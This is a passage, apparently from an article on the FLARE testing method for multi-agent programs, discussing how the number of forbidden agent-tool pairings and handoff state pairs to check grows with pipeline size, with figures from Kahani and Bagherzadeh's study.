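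FLARE's programs are also much smaller than OpenClaw, with 80 to 550 lines of code compared with 851,000. In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's first study, the program with 12 agents took more than five of the eleven hours of testing, mostly because it had so many forbidden pairings. A pipeline with 50 agents and 50 tools would have 2,500 pairings to check. Adding states would also multiply the number of pairs to cover for each handoff. If each of the 11 handoffs in the 12-agent program had two sending transitions and three receiving states, as in the airline example, the program would have up to 66 feasible pairs instead of 11 obligations.
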